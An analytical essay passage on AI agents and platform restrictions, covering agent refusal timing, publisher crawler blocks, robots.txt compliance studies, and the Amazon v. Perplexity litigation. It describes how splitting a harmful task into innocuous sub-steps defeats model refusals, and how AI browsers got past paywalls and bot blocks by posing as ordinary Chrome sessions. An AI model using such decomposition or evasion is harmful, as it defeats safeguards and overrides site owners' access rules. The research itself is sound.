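Agents also differ in when they refuse. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) describes models that refuse a harmful task only after several steps, when they may already have gathered information or changed something. Sun and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5.4 refused more often over a whole phone task than at its first step. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), Ding, Zhai and colleagues found that the Claude models they studied nearly always refused at the first step if they refused at all, so a provider cannot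 assume that a model that starts a task will refuse later, when the harm becomes visible.

### Dividing a task between models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in their 2024 paper *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can combine individually safe models to achieve a harmful result. Ding and colleagues found a related weakness in ordinary agent software, where one model often plans the work and another carries it out. They tested agents on 300 computer tasks with innocent instructions but dangerous surroundings or results, such as a fake login page or a document containing passwords. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something harmful in at least one of three runs on 73.0 per cent of the tasks. In a system that divided the work between models, the figure was 92.7 per cent.

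To find out why, Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Claude had refused when working alone but the divided system had carried out. Claude caused harm in 27.9 per cent of them when given the original instruction again, and in 79.1 per cent when given the planning model's list of smaller steps. The steps left out the purpose that had made the danger recognisable. A model-level safeguard therefore works best when the model can see the whole task, and a provider that splits up tasks may weaken that safeguard without changing the model.

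### How far alignment training generalises

If refusals learned in chat do not carry over to tool use, a company can train the model on tool use directly. Microsoft did this with Fara1.5, a model for operating computers. It trained the model to refuse harmful tasks and to stop and ask the user when information is missing, the task is ambiguous, or the next step is an irreversible action the user has not authorised (*Fara-1.5*, 2026). Because the model itself is trained to pause, the pause does not depend on a particular confirmation button.

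But a company can't include every website and tool in its training examples, so the lesson has to carry over to new ones. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported some success with this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. This suggests that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour may carry over better than training it on examples, though fictional dilemmas are very different from tasks such as using a shop's checkout page.

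Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training can generalise, because Lindsey was describing what often happens. Providers that want a refusal to hold in a browser therefore still have to test it there.

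### Acts that only a platform forbids

Most of these tests use requests that are harmful in any setting, such as writing a scam message. But shops, publishers and schools mostly want to restrict acts that are harmless in themselves. A model that refuses every scam may still buy a kettle from a shop that excludes agents, because nothing in the user's request gives it a reason to refuse.

In Sun and colleagues' tests, refusals depended heavily on how a request was worded. At the first step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 32.4 per cent of the tasks involving harassment and abuse, where the instruction contained an insult or a threat, but only 5.9 per cent of those involving false information. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2 per cent of the harassment tasks and 1.4 per cent of the fraud tasks, many of which looked like requests to send ordinary messages. GPT-5.4 was more consistent, refusing 51.3 per cent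 of the harassment tasks and 41.7 per cent of the fraud tasks. Since fraud is illegal as well as harmful, models would probably overlook a shop's ban on agents even more often.

Tests with innocent instructions come closer to the problem. Ding and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 73.0 per cent of tasks on their own test, which uses such instructions, compared with 9.0 per cent on OS-Harm, an earlier test that includes openly malicious requests. *OSGuard* (2026) also uses harmless instructions and checks whether an agent respects limits that arise from the state of the computer it is using. A notice on a quiz page that students must work alone would be such a limit. However, these tests mostly concern damage and security, and an agent that learned to avoid phishing pages would not have learned anything about Amazon's rules.

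A company could train its models to refuse purchases from shops that exclude agents, but the list of shops would change after the training ended. The system prompt or the agent's software is a better place for the list, because the provider can update it every day. The model would still have to follow the shop's rule against its user's wishes. This is possible, since some agents declined to fill in paid surveys when *A Penny for Your Prompts* tested them.

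Existing tests of whether agents follow an organisation's rules usually make this easier than it would be on a real website. *SEAM* (2026), which tests whether agents notice everyday dangers such as allergies, points out that these tests state the rule the agent must respect. They show whether an agent obeys a rule it has been given, which is useful to an employer who writes the agent's instructions. But a shop's rule may be in its robots.txt file or on a terms page that the agent doesn't need to open to buy a kettle.

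## Reading and scraping: publishers' blocks and AI browsers

Many news publishers use robots.txt to keep AI companies away from their articles. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that about 75 per cent of the top publishers had blocked AI crawlers, beginning in mid-2023, and that news sites did this more often than other websites. Publishers aimed these blocks mainly at crawlers that identify themselves, not at the browsers people use to read the news, so browser agents can still reach the articles.

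### The Columbia Journalism Review test

In October 2025, shortly after OpenAI released Atlas, Aisvarya Chandrasekar and Klaudia Jaźwińska described a test of AI browsers in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls*. They asked for the full text of a 9,000-word, subscriber-only article in MIT Technology Review. The standard ChatGPT and Perplexity chatbots both replied that they could not access it because the magazine had blocked their companies' crawlers. Atlas and Perplexity's Comet returned the text when given the same prompt.

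The browsers got past both publishers' crawler blocks and their paywalls. Atlas and Comet appear in a website's logs as ordinary Chrome sessions, so a publisher that tried to block them might also turn away human readers. MIT Technology Review's paywall sent the whole article to the visitor's browser and then covered it with a pop-up asking the visitor to subscribe or log in. An agent can still read the text underneath. National Geographic and the Philadelphia Inquirer used the same design.

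The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg check the visitor's subscription before they send the full text, so an agent without a subscriber's login never receives it. Checking before sending is closer to complete mediation, and MIT Technology Review could have stopped Atlas this way without having to recognise it as an agent. But such a paywall doesn't protect free articles, and once a subscriber has logged in, the agent can read whatever the subscriber can.

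A chatbot may also get less from a page than a browser agent does when neither is blocked. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested the software that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use to fetch pages for their models. None of it read text that a page adds by running a script, as many websites do. A browser agent should see that text, since its browser runs the script.

CJR's comparison is based on one article and two companies, so it shows that the bypass was possible but not how often it would work. Later research supports part of CJR's explanation. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, recorded seven browsing agents and a group of people as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently enough for the researchers to pick out all seven, so CJR went too far in calling Atlas's agent indistinguishable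 from a person. But Cloudflare, which many websites use to filter their traffic, detected only one of the seven as a bot.

Many websites do not stop even simple bots. Rijo (2026) reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that the security company DataDome sent ten automated test visitors to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3 per cent let all ten through. DataDome sells bot protection, so it benefits from alarming results.

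### When the agent finds other coverage

Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska also noticed that Atlas, unlike Comet, seemed to avoid publishers that were suing OpenAI. They asked Atlas to summarise an article from PCMag, whose parent company, Ziff Davis, had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement that April. Atlas based its summary on tweets about the article, syndicated copies, citations in other outlets and related coverage. For an article in the New York Times, which was also suing OpenAI, Atlas instead summarised reports from the Guardian, the Washington Post, Reuters and the Associated Press. Three of those four had licensing agreements with OpenAI.

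Atlas arguably respected the restriction in the Times case. It stayed off the newspaper's pages, and the Times has no exclusive right to the events it reports. A reader without AI could have read about them in Reuters. The PCMag summary is harder to defend because Atlas was reconstructing a particular article. PCMag's block does not cover syndicated copies on other websites, but a reader who gets the article's substance from Atlas has as little reason to visit PCMag as if Atlas had opened the page. Whether a substitute respects a publisher's restriction therefore depends on whether it reports the same news or reproduces the same work. In both cases the reader should know which sources the summary uses, since someone who asks for the Times's account may not want a combination of four other accounts.

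Publishers lose readers whether they let the agent in or keep it out. CJR calls this a catch-22, because keeping the agent out sends it to competitors. Blocking crawlers may also lose them readers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* found that total traffic fell after publishers blocked crawlers. The estimated effect on human visits was also negative, though imprecise.

If OpenAI deliberately made Atlas avoid certain publishers, that suggests it could keep an agent away from any publisher that asked, as it later kept its Shopping Research feature off Amazon's pages.

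### Training, fetching and assisted reading

AI companies read web pages for several purposes, and a publisher may reasonably object to one and accept another. In training, crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot collect pages in bulk to build a model. In fetching, a chatbot loads a page to help answer a question a user has just asked. OpenAI does this through ChatGPT-User and Anthropic through Claude-User. In assisted reading, an agent reads a page that its user has paid for or is otherwise allowed to open, usually in the user's own browser.

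Because the crawlers have separate names, a website can ban GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. Many owners do this. A Cloudflare snapshot of 4,242 robots.txt files from 28 September 2026, reported by the website TechnologyChecker, contained 1.6 bans on GPTBot for every explicit permission, but only 0.91 for OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7 per cent of top websites banned AI crawlers by name, while another 27.2 per cent banned every bot. Zyte sells scraping tools, so its commercial interest is opposite to DataDome's.

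Atlas's reading of MIT Technology Review was hard to tell from assisted reading on the website's side, but no subscriber was involved. Assisted reading can also supply training data. According to CJR, OpenAI said it would not train on pages that people viewed in Atlas unless they opted in, and would not train on pages that had blocked its scraper. ChatGPT could still remember "key details" from what the user browsed. CJR said it was unclear how much OpenAI was learning from paywalled articles that subscribers opened for the agent.

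Unlike a page someone visits personally, a page fetched by a chatbot may also be used to answer other people. Chen, Canini and colleagues put several secret codes on a test page and asked a chatbot for one of them so that it would fetch the page. They then used another account to ask for a different code. If the chatbot answered correctly without a new request reaching their server, the service must have reused a stored copy. The ChatGPT and Claude apps did this across two people's accounts in all three trials. Through the API, OpenAI kept using a stored copy for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic and xAI often did so for a day or more. A publisher that charges for each fetch may therefore receive one payment for many answers.

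### Whether AI companies obey robots.txt

In early 2025, OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, obeyed a complete ban but usually broke a partial one. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) gave one of their university's websites a series of increasingly strict robots.txt files, each for two weeks. The strictest banned most bots from every page, so a bot could comply only by requesting nothing except the robots.txt file itself. ChatGPT-User, GPTBot and ClaudeBot complied fully, but only 20 per cent of requests from Perplexity's crawler and 3 per cent of those from ByteDance's Bytespider did. When the website allowed access to just one section, only 13 per cent of ChatGPT-User's requests complied.

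In December 2025, OpenAI removed the language about ChatGPT-User complying with robots.txt from its documentation, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. OpenAI now says the rules may not apply because a user starts each visit. Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, and according to Google's documentation, fetchers of this kind generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file, including the one that fetches pages for users.

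The behaviour of OpenAI's and Anthropic's software matches these statements. In tests between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues found that Claude-User had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9 per cent of its page requests. ChatGPT-User never requested the file. The test websites allowed all crawlers, so the researchers measured whether the software checked for rules, not whether it would have obeyed a ban. But if ChatGPT-User never reads the file, it can follow a publisher's ban only if OpenAI supplies the rule in some other way.

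xAI's fetcher was harder to assess because it used the user-agent strings of ordinary browsers. It typically sent six requests per question, from addresses spread over more than a thousand networks. A publisher could not use robots.txt to single it out, and the researchers could not tell whether any request for the file came from it.

Figures from TollBit, which sells websites a paywall for bots, suggest that AI bots bypassed robots.txt more often as 2025 went on. According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), 13.26 per cent of AI bot requests did so in the second quarter. Digiday reports that TollBit's figure for the fourth quarter was 30 per cent, and 42 per cent for ChatGPT-User.

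In TollBit's latest data, which cover the first half of 2026, about 15 per cent of the AI page fetchers it identified in Europe reached pages that a website had placed off limits, PPC Land reports. TollBit's earlier figures are shares of requests and cover a different set of bots, so the new figure does not show that compliance improved. ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European websites that had banned it by name. TollBit counts every such visit as a bypass, even if the bot's operator has never promised to follow robots.txt.

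*The Agentic Web Index*, from Known Agents, reports much higher compliance, with bots following robots.txt 98.5 per cent of the time across more than 5,000 websites. Known Agents sells tools for writing robots.txt files, so it has an interest in showing that the files work. Its figure also covers all bots, and search engine crawlers and marketing tools make far more visits than AI fetchers. A publisher can probably rely on robots.txt for most traditional crawlers and for Anthropic's bots, but not for ChatGPT-User. Neither set of figures shows what happens when an agent appears to a site as an ordinary Chrome session.

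### How much traffic comes from agents

Whether bots have overtaken people on the web, as headlines announced in 2026, depends on which requests are counted. Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking and charging bots, put them at 35.5 per cent of all web requests in the third quarter, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). When Cloudflare counted only requests for web pages themselves, bots made up 57.4 per cent in the week to 5 June, PPC Land reports. The shares probably differ because a person's browser also requests the images and other files on each page, which many bots skip.

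Most of these bots are unrelated to agents. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, cites data from the company 51Degrees showing that visits from AI bots grew by more than 60 per cent in a year. TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits at the end of 2025, up from one for every 200 at the start of that year, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.

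Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms is growing faster still. Fortune (2026) cites a 7,851 per cent increase over a year, measured by the cybersecurity firm HUMAN Security. The increase was from a very small base, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) notes that agents remained a tiny percentage of the total in the same data. Training crawlers accounted for 67.5 per cent of AI-driven traffic. For most publishers, then, crawlers and fetchers still generate much more traffic than browser agents. The counts may miss some assisted reading, though, because an agent that passes for a person would usually be logged as one.

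### Lawsuits over scraping

American publishers and platforms have tried to make these restrictions legally binding, partly through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis sued OpenAI for crawling its websites despite their robots.txt files. On 15 December 2025, Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, ruled that ignoring a robots.txt file is not circumvention under the DMCA. According to the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), the ruling left other claims open, including copyright infringement in the chatbot's answers.

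Reddit's case against Perplexity concerns a stronger barrier, Google's SearchGuard, a system of browser tests and puzzles meant to keep automated software off Google's search results pages. Reddit sued in October 2025, alleging that Perplexity had obtained Reddit posts through SerpApi, a company that scrapes those pages, and that SerpApi got past SearchGuard by imitating human visitors. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) also says that Perplexity cited Reddit forty times as often after Reddit told it to stop.

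Perplexity replied that it had only bought scraped data, and that the DMCA does not make a buyer liable for a supplier's circumvention, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). But in July 2026 another New York judge, Paul Engelmayer, allowed the main circumvention claim to proceed against both companies. He found that Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity ran the queries itself, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). He also rejected the defendants' argument that SearchGuard could not control access to posts that anyone could read, comparing SearchGuard to facial recognition that opens a front door for residents but not for other visitors.

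The ruling decided only that Reddit's allegations, if true, could support some of its claims. The judge dismissed the claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment, and a DMCA claim about technology that enables copying. Reddit can still pursue a conspiracy claim and a claim that SerpApi supplied circumvention tools.

SerpApi responded in August with antitrust claims, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*. SerpApi alleges that since July 2024 Reddit has shown Google a robots.txt file that permits crawling and everyone else one that forbids it. Bing, DuckDuckGo and other search engines then lost access to new posts. SerpApi points out that Google introduced SearchGuard only in January 2025, and argues that Reddit's earlier exclusion of Google's rivals was commercial and did not protect copyright.

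Google has had less success with a similar case. A California judge dismissed its DMCA suit against SerpApi in July 2026 but let Google file a new version, and in August SerpApi asked the court to end the case permanently. Loeb & Loeb attribute the different outcomes to the details of the complaints, since Reddit described the restrictions in its agreement with Google, while Google did not set out the terms of its licences. Reddit also sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, relying on contract and trespass claims instead of the DMCA.

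Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, argued in *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) that Reddit's suit threatens the open web. In July 2026, he objected that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi had scraped Google rather than Reddit. He also warned that charging AI companies for access locks other people out. Judge Engelmayer rejected the argument that only copyright owners can sue under the DMCA, and noted that Reddit had written tens of thousands of posts and comments itself. Masnick's concern about other people's access remains, and SerpApi's account of the search engines that lost access to Reddit illustrates it.

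The New York rulings suggest that a publisher has a better chance under the DMCA if it uses a technical check to block software than if it only states a rule. But neither case involved an agent reading a page in its user's browser, and neither settles whether a pop-up over text the browser has already received counts as an access control.

### Whether readers may choose their own tools

Publishers argue that they fund their reporting through subscriptions and advertising, which depend on people visiting their sites. An AI answer often replaces the visit. Chen, Canini and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1 per cent of the time. Publishers can also sell licences to AI companies, but only if those companies cannot easily get the articles for free. Judge Engelmayer accepted a version of this argument when he found it plausible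 that SerpApi's tool had removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence from Reddit.

Publishers also want control over their work after they publish it. When Chen and Canini's team changed a test page, Anthropic's and xAI's services could keep serving the old version for a day or more. A newspaper that corrects an accusation would want readers to see the correction sooner. Reddit makes a similar complaint about posts that users have deleted, some of which discuss addiction, trauma or other sensitive subjects.

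The reply is that readers may choose their own reading tools. People already use software to enlarge an article, translate it, read it aloud or remove the advertisements, usually without asking the publisher. A subscriber who has an agent summarise an article has paid for the article and could have written the summary by hand. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a similar view of agents in Amazon's case against Perplexity, treating the user as the one who accesses the website and the agent as a tool.

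This reply is convincing for a subscriber's own reading, provided the agent does not pass the article on. It does not justify what Atlas and Comet did with the MIT Technology Review article, because readers' freedom to choose a tool does not give them a right to articles they have not paid for. The reply is also weaker for chatbots that fetch pages. OpenAI exempts ChatGPT-User from robots.txt because a person asked for the page, but it then uses the same copy to answer other people's questions. OpenAI could strengthen its argument by discarding each page after answering the user who requested it.

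Free articles with advertisements are the hardest case. The reader is entitled to open the page, but the publisher earns money only if a person sees the advertisements. Cloudflare has sided with publishers. Since 15 September 2026, it has blocked training crawlers and agents by default from pages with advertisements on websites new to its network, PPC Land reports, though website owners can change the setting. Its definition of agents includes ChatGPT-User and models that operate a person's Chrome browser. The default therefore treats a reader's own agent much like a company's fetcher, although only the fetcher is likely to share the page with strangers. The block can stop only agents that Cloudflare recognises.

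## Buying: Amazon's attempt to exclude a shopping agent

Amazon offers its own AI shopping assistants and has tried for about two years to keep some other companies' agents out of its store. Its dispute with Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, led to the first federal appeals court ruling on whether an AI company breaks anti-hacking law when its agent shops using a customer's account.

### Amazon's assistants and Perplexity's

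Rufus is a chatbot in Amazon's shop, and Amazon decides what it can recommend and what it can do with an order. Amazon has also tested Buy For Me, which buys products from other companies' websites while the customer stays in Amazon's app, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Amazon can change or withdraw either product at any time.

Comet's agent, which the courts call the Assistant, acts for the customer in the customer's own browser, following instructions from Perplexity's servers. A customer who has logged in to Amazon can ask it to find and buy a kettle, or to compare several first. If Amazon designed Rufus to favour certain kettles, the customer could use Comet to choose differently, and Amazon could not prevent this by changing a setting.

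### From a private request to a lawsuit

Around late 2024, Amazon first asked Perplexity to stop sending agents to its shop. Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). In August 2025, Amazon also extended its robots.txt file to cover bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the case, says that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon tried technical blocks anyway, but Comet still got in.

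On 31 October 2025, Amazon sent Perplexity a formal demand to stop. Perplexity published a blog post on 4 November accusing Amazon of bullying, and Amazon sued the same day. Amazon argued in its complaint that Perplexity's "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" but was no less unlawful (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025).

Amazon was open to some outside agents. Five days before the suit, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company was "having conversations" with possible partners. CX Dive, a trade publication, took the lawsuit as a sign that Amazon wanted to work with outside agents on its own terms.

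### An injunction that never took effect

On 9 March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found the question close but saw "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken federal and state law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose, and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected.

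Judge Chesney held that an agent's access could be unlawful even if the customer had given it permission, because Amazon had prohibited it. Her reasoning would have let other shops exclude agents in the same way. Many retailers took the order as a sign that they could keep outside agents away from their customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

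The judge delayed her order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. On 17 March, just before the order was due to take effect, two judges of the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused it until the appeal was over, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). At the June hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban under a computer fraud law written decades before such agents existed, according to Riley's *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (2026).

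A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel threw out the injunction on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's agent "uniquely reckless". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September and that the case went back to the lower court.

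The ruling freed Perplexity from a court order but did not require Amazon to allow Comet, so Amazon can still try to detect and block the Assistant.

### What it means to access a computer

Amazon had sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says that, under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, had no authorisation or exceeded it, obtained information this way, and thereby caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The panel rejected the claim on the first of these points, because it thought Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers.

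The panel interpreted accessing a computer as entering the computer system itself. The judges first asked whether Perplexity's servers communicate with Amazon's. They do not, because only the customer's browser requests pages from Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive a picture of a page already on the customer's screen and send instructions back to the customer's computer.

Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers play an active role because they direct the Assistant within a customer's account. The panel therefore also considered whether Perplexity enters Amazon's computers by using the Assistant as its tool. It decided that the customer enters, with the Assistant's help. It also held that the Assistant itself could not be the intruder, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and that word refers to a person, not to software, however advanced.

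The judges supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA uses the same definition of access for crimes and civil suits. If the Assistant's shopping counted as unauthorised access by Perplexity, the customers who helped it might be criminals too. The California law defines access more broadly, but the judges thought liability under it also depends on who accesses the computer or causes the access, so that claim failed for the same reason.

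The argument about the word "whoever" rules out the Assistant as the intruder but not Perplexity, because the definition quoted in the opinion covers companies as well as individuals. Two facts together protect Perplexity: its servers did not communicate with Amazon's, and the customer asked for the purchase.

The customer's request seems the better of these reasons. Suppose a criminal takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to enter a bank's computers. Most people would say the criminal broke in, even though the criminal's own machine never communicates with the bank. Comet is different because the laptop's owner asked it to buy the kettle.

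Future cases may still depend on whether an agent's messages go through the customer's computer. Cooley's lawyers advise that an agent carries more legal risk if they do not. Meta's agent, Muse, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). If a customer asked both Muse and Perplexity's Comet to buy the same kettle, a court might find that Meta had accessed Amazon's computers but Perplexity had not. That would encourage companies to build agents into the customer's browser, where shops have the most difficulty telling them from the customer.

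### Why an older case did not save the injunction

Judge Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website where people could manage their accounts on several social networks. Facebook told Power to stop and tried to block it, but Power carried on with its users' permission. The court held Power liable under the CFAA. It compared Power to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box, then takes a shotgun to the bank. Once the bank has thrown him out, the friend's permission does not entitle him to return.

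Power's case closely resembles Comet's. Amazon had also sent a letter and put up a block, and Perplexity also relied on its users' permission. But the 2026 panel pointed out that Power's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook without first going through a user's machine. And the earlier court had focused on whether Power was authorised, and had assumed that Power was the one accessing Facebook.

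The panel found *Meta v. BrandTotal* closer in one respect, since in both cases the maker's servers had no direct contact with the website. BrandTotal's browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer, and a court declined to treat this as access to Meta's servers. The Assistant does more than that extension, because it also clicks and types.

The panel ruled only on access, so it did not decide whether a customer can authorise an agent that the shop has banned. *Power Ventures* remains good law on that point. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), a lawyer's commentary that welcomes the ruling, notes that it did not revoke *Power Ventures* outright, although some people had hoped it would. An AI company whose own servers visited a shop after receiving such a letter could still lose in court.

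### What Amazon can still do

The panel that ruled on Amazon's injunction against Perplexity considered two statutes, on the evidence available at an early stage of the case, and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic.

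Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists several claims that remain possible. One is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property, here Amazon's servers. Another is tortious interference, such as inducing customers to break their contracts with Amazon. A third is violation of the DMCA's ban on circumventing technical barriers, under which Reddit's case against Perplexity is going ahead.

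The panel also said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. *hiQ v. LinkedIn* shows how much such terms can matter. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ's scraping of public LinkedIn pages was not unauthorised access under the CFAA. The lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray point out that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

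Amazon may find contract law harder to use. HiQ itself breached LinkedIn's agreement, whereas Comet shops through Amazon customers' accounts. The most obvious defendants would therefore be those customers, whose business Amazon wants. To win against Perplexity, Amazon would probably have to show that Perplexity had accepted the terms itself or had induced customers to break them.

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The August ruling depended heavily on the servers' behavior, so proof of a mistake about it could reopen the question of access.

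### Amazon's reasons and the replies to them

Amazon's most serious argument is about security. In its October letter, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. It added that when an agent hides its identity, it interferes with Amazon's efforts to manage such risks. Perplexity answered that Comet stores login details only on the customer's device, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025).

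That addresses the complaint about passwords but not the one about shopping histories. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, and a screenshot of an Amazon account can show past orders or a home address. Judge Chesney had given weight to this transfer. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing, but it was deciding whether Amazon needed protection before a trial, not whether Comet was safe. An agent that reads product pages written by strangers could also encounter instructions planted in them. Amazon has good reason to want to know which orders come from agents, even if that does not justify refusing all such orders.

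Amazon's complaints about customer experience are less persuasive. It said that Comet did not offer to add products to a customer's existing delivery and might not find the best price. Perplexity replied that easier shopping would bring Amazon more sales and happier customers. The panel thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak and abstract. A customer who pays too much for a kettle can also stop using Comet. The complaint about deliveries is stronger, because Amazon may have to pay for an extra shipment when the customer would have been happy to combine the orders.

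Perplexity says Amazon's real motive is advertising. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from ads in 2025, roughly a tenth of its revenue, and an agent can ignore sponsored results. Amazon instead argued in its complaint that it had to build new detection systems to filter out Comet's automated traffic. Advertisers would presumably not want to pay for ads shown only to software.

Losing advertising revenue would hurt Amazon, and the company might raise fees or prices to make up for it. But customers have no duty to look at sponsored listings before they buy a kettle. Amazon is also better off than a publisher whose readers send agents to read free articles, because Amazon still makes the sale.

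In a public statement, Amazon also compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's or an airline's decision not to take part. Perplexity again compared its agent to a human assistant and said Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor".

Comet fits neither comparison exactly. It acts in one customer's account, as an employee would, but Perplexity supplies the same assistant to everyone who installs Comet and can change every copy's behavior overnight. That is a good reason for Perplexity to identify its agent and answer for the agent's faults, but a weaker reason to let Amazon veto which agents customers use. Amazon's principle would also apply to its own agent, Buy For Me, so other shops should be able to refuse it.

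Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity mainly because of the legal precedent a victory for Amazon could set. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined, asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the injunction. So did ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute. The Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* describes the ACLU brief as urging the court to reject Amazon's broader interpretation of the anti-hacking laws. Under that interpretation, a company could use a criminal law to enforce its preferences about which software its customers run.

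Amazon had made its wishes clear, and Eric Goldman, a law professor who added his own comments to McCarthy's article, asks why the law should not back them up. Website owners need some power to exclude visitors so they can fend off attacks. But Goldman also expects them to claim more of this power than they need, and he worries that people could get into legal trouble for ordinary visits to websites whose rules they had not checked. He sees no easy answer. The Ninth Circuit kept criminal law out of the matter but left Amazon its contracts and technical blocks, which seems sensible for now.

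### Who performs an agent's act

The Ninth Circuit decided only who accesses a website, but an agent's user might be responsible for other acts too. Another court might have to decide who agreed to a sale, who copied a page, or who pays when the agent orders the wrong quantity, and the answer need not be the same for each. Goldman compares the question of responsibility with the *Cablevision* case, in which a company kept customers' television recordings on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button.

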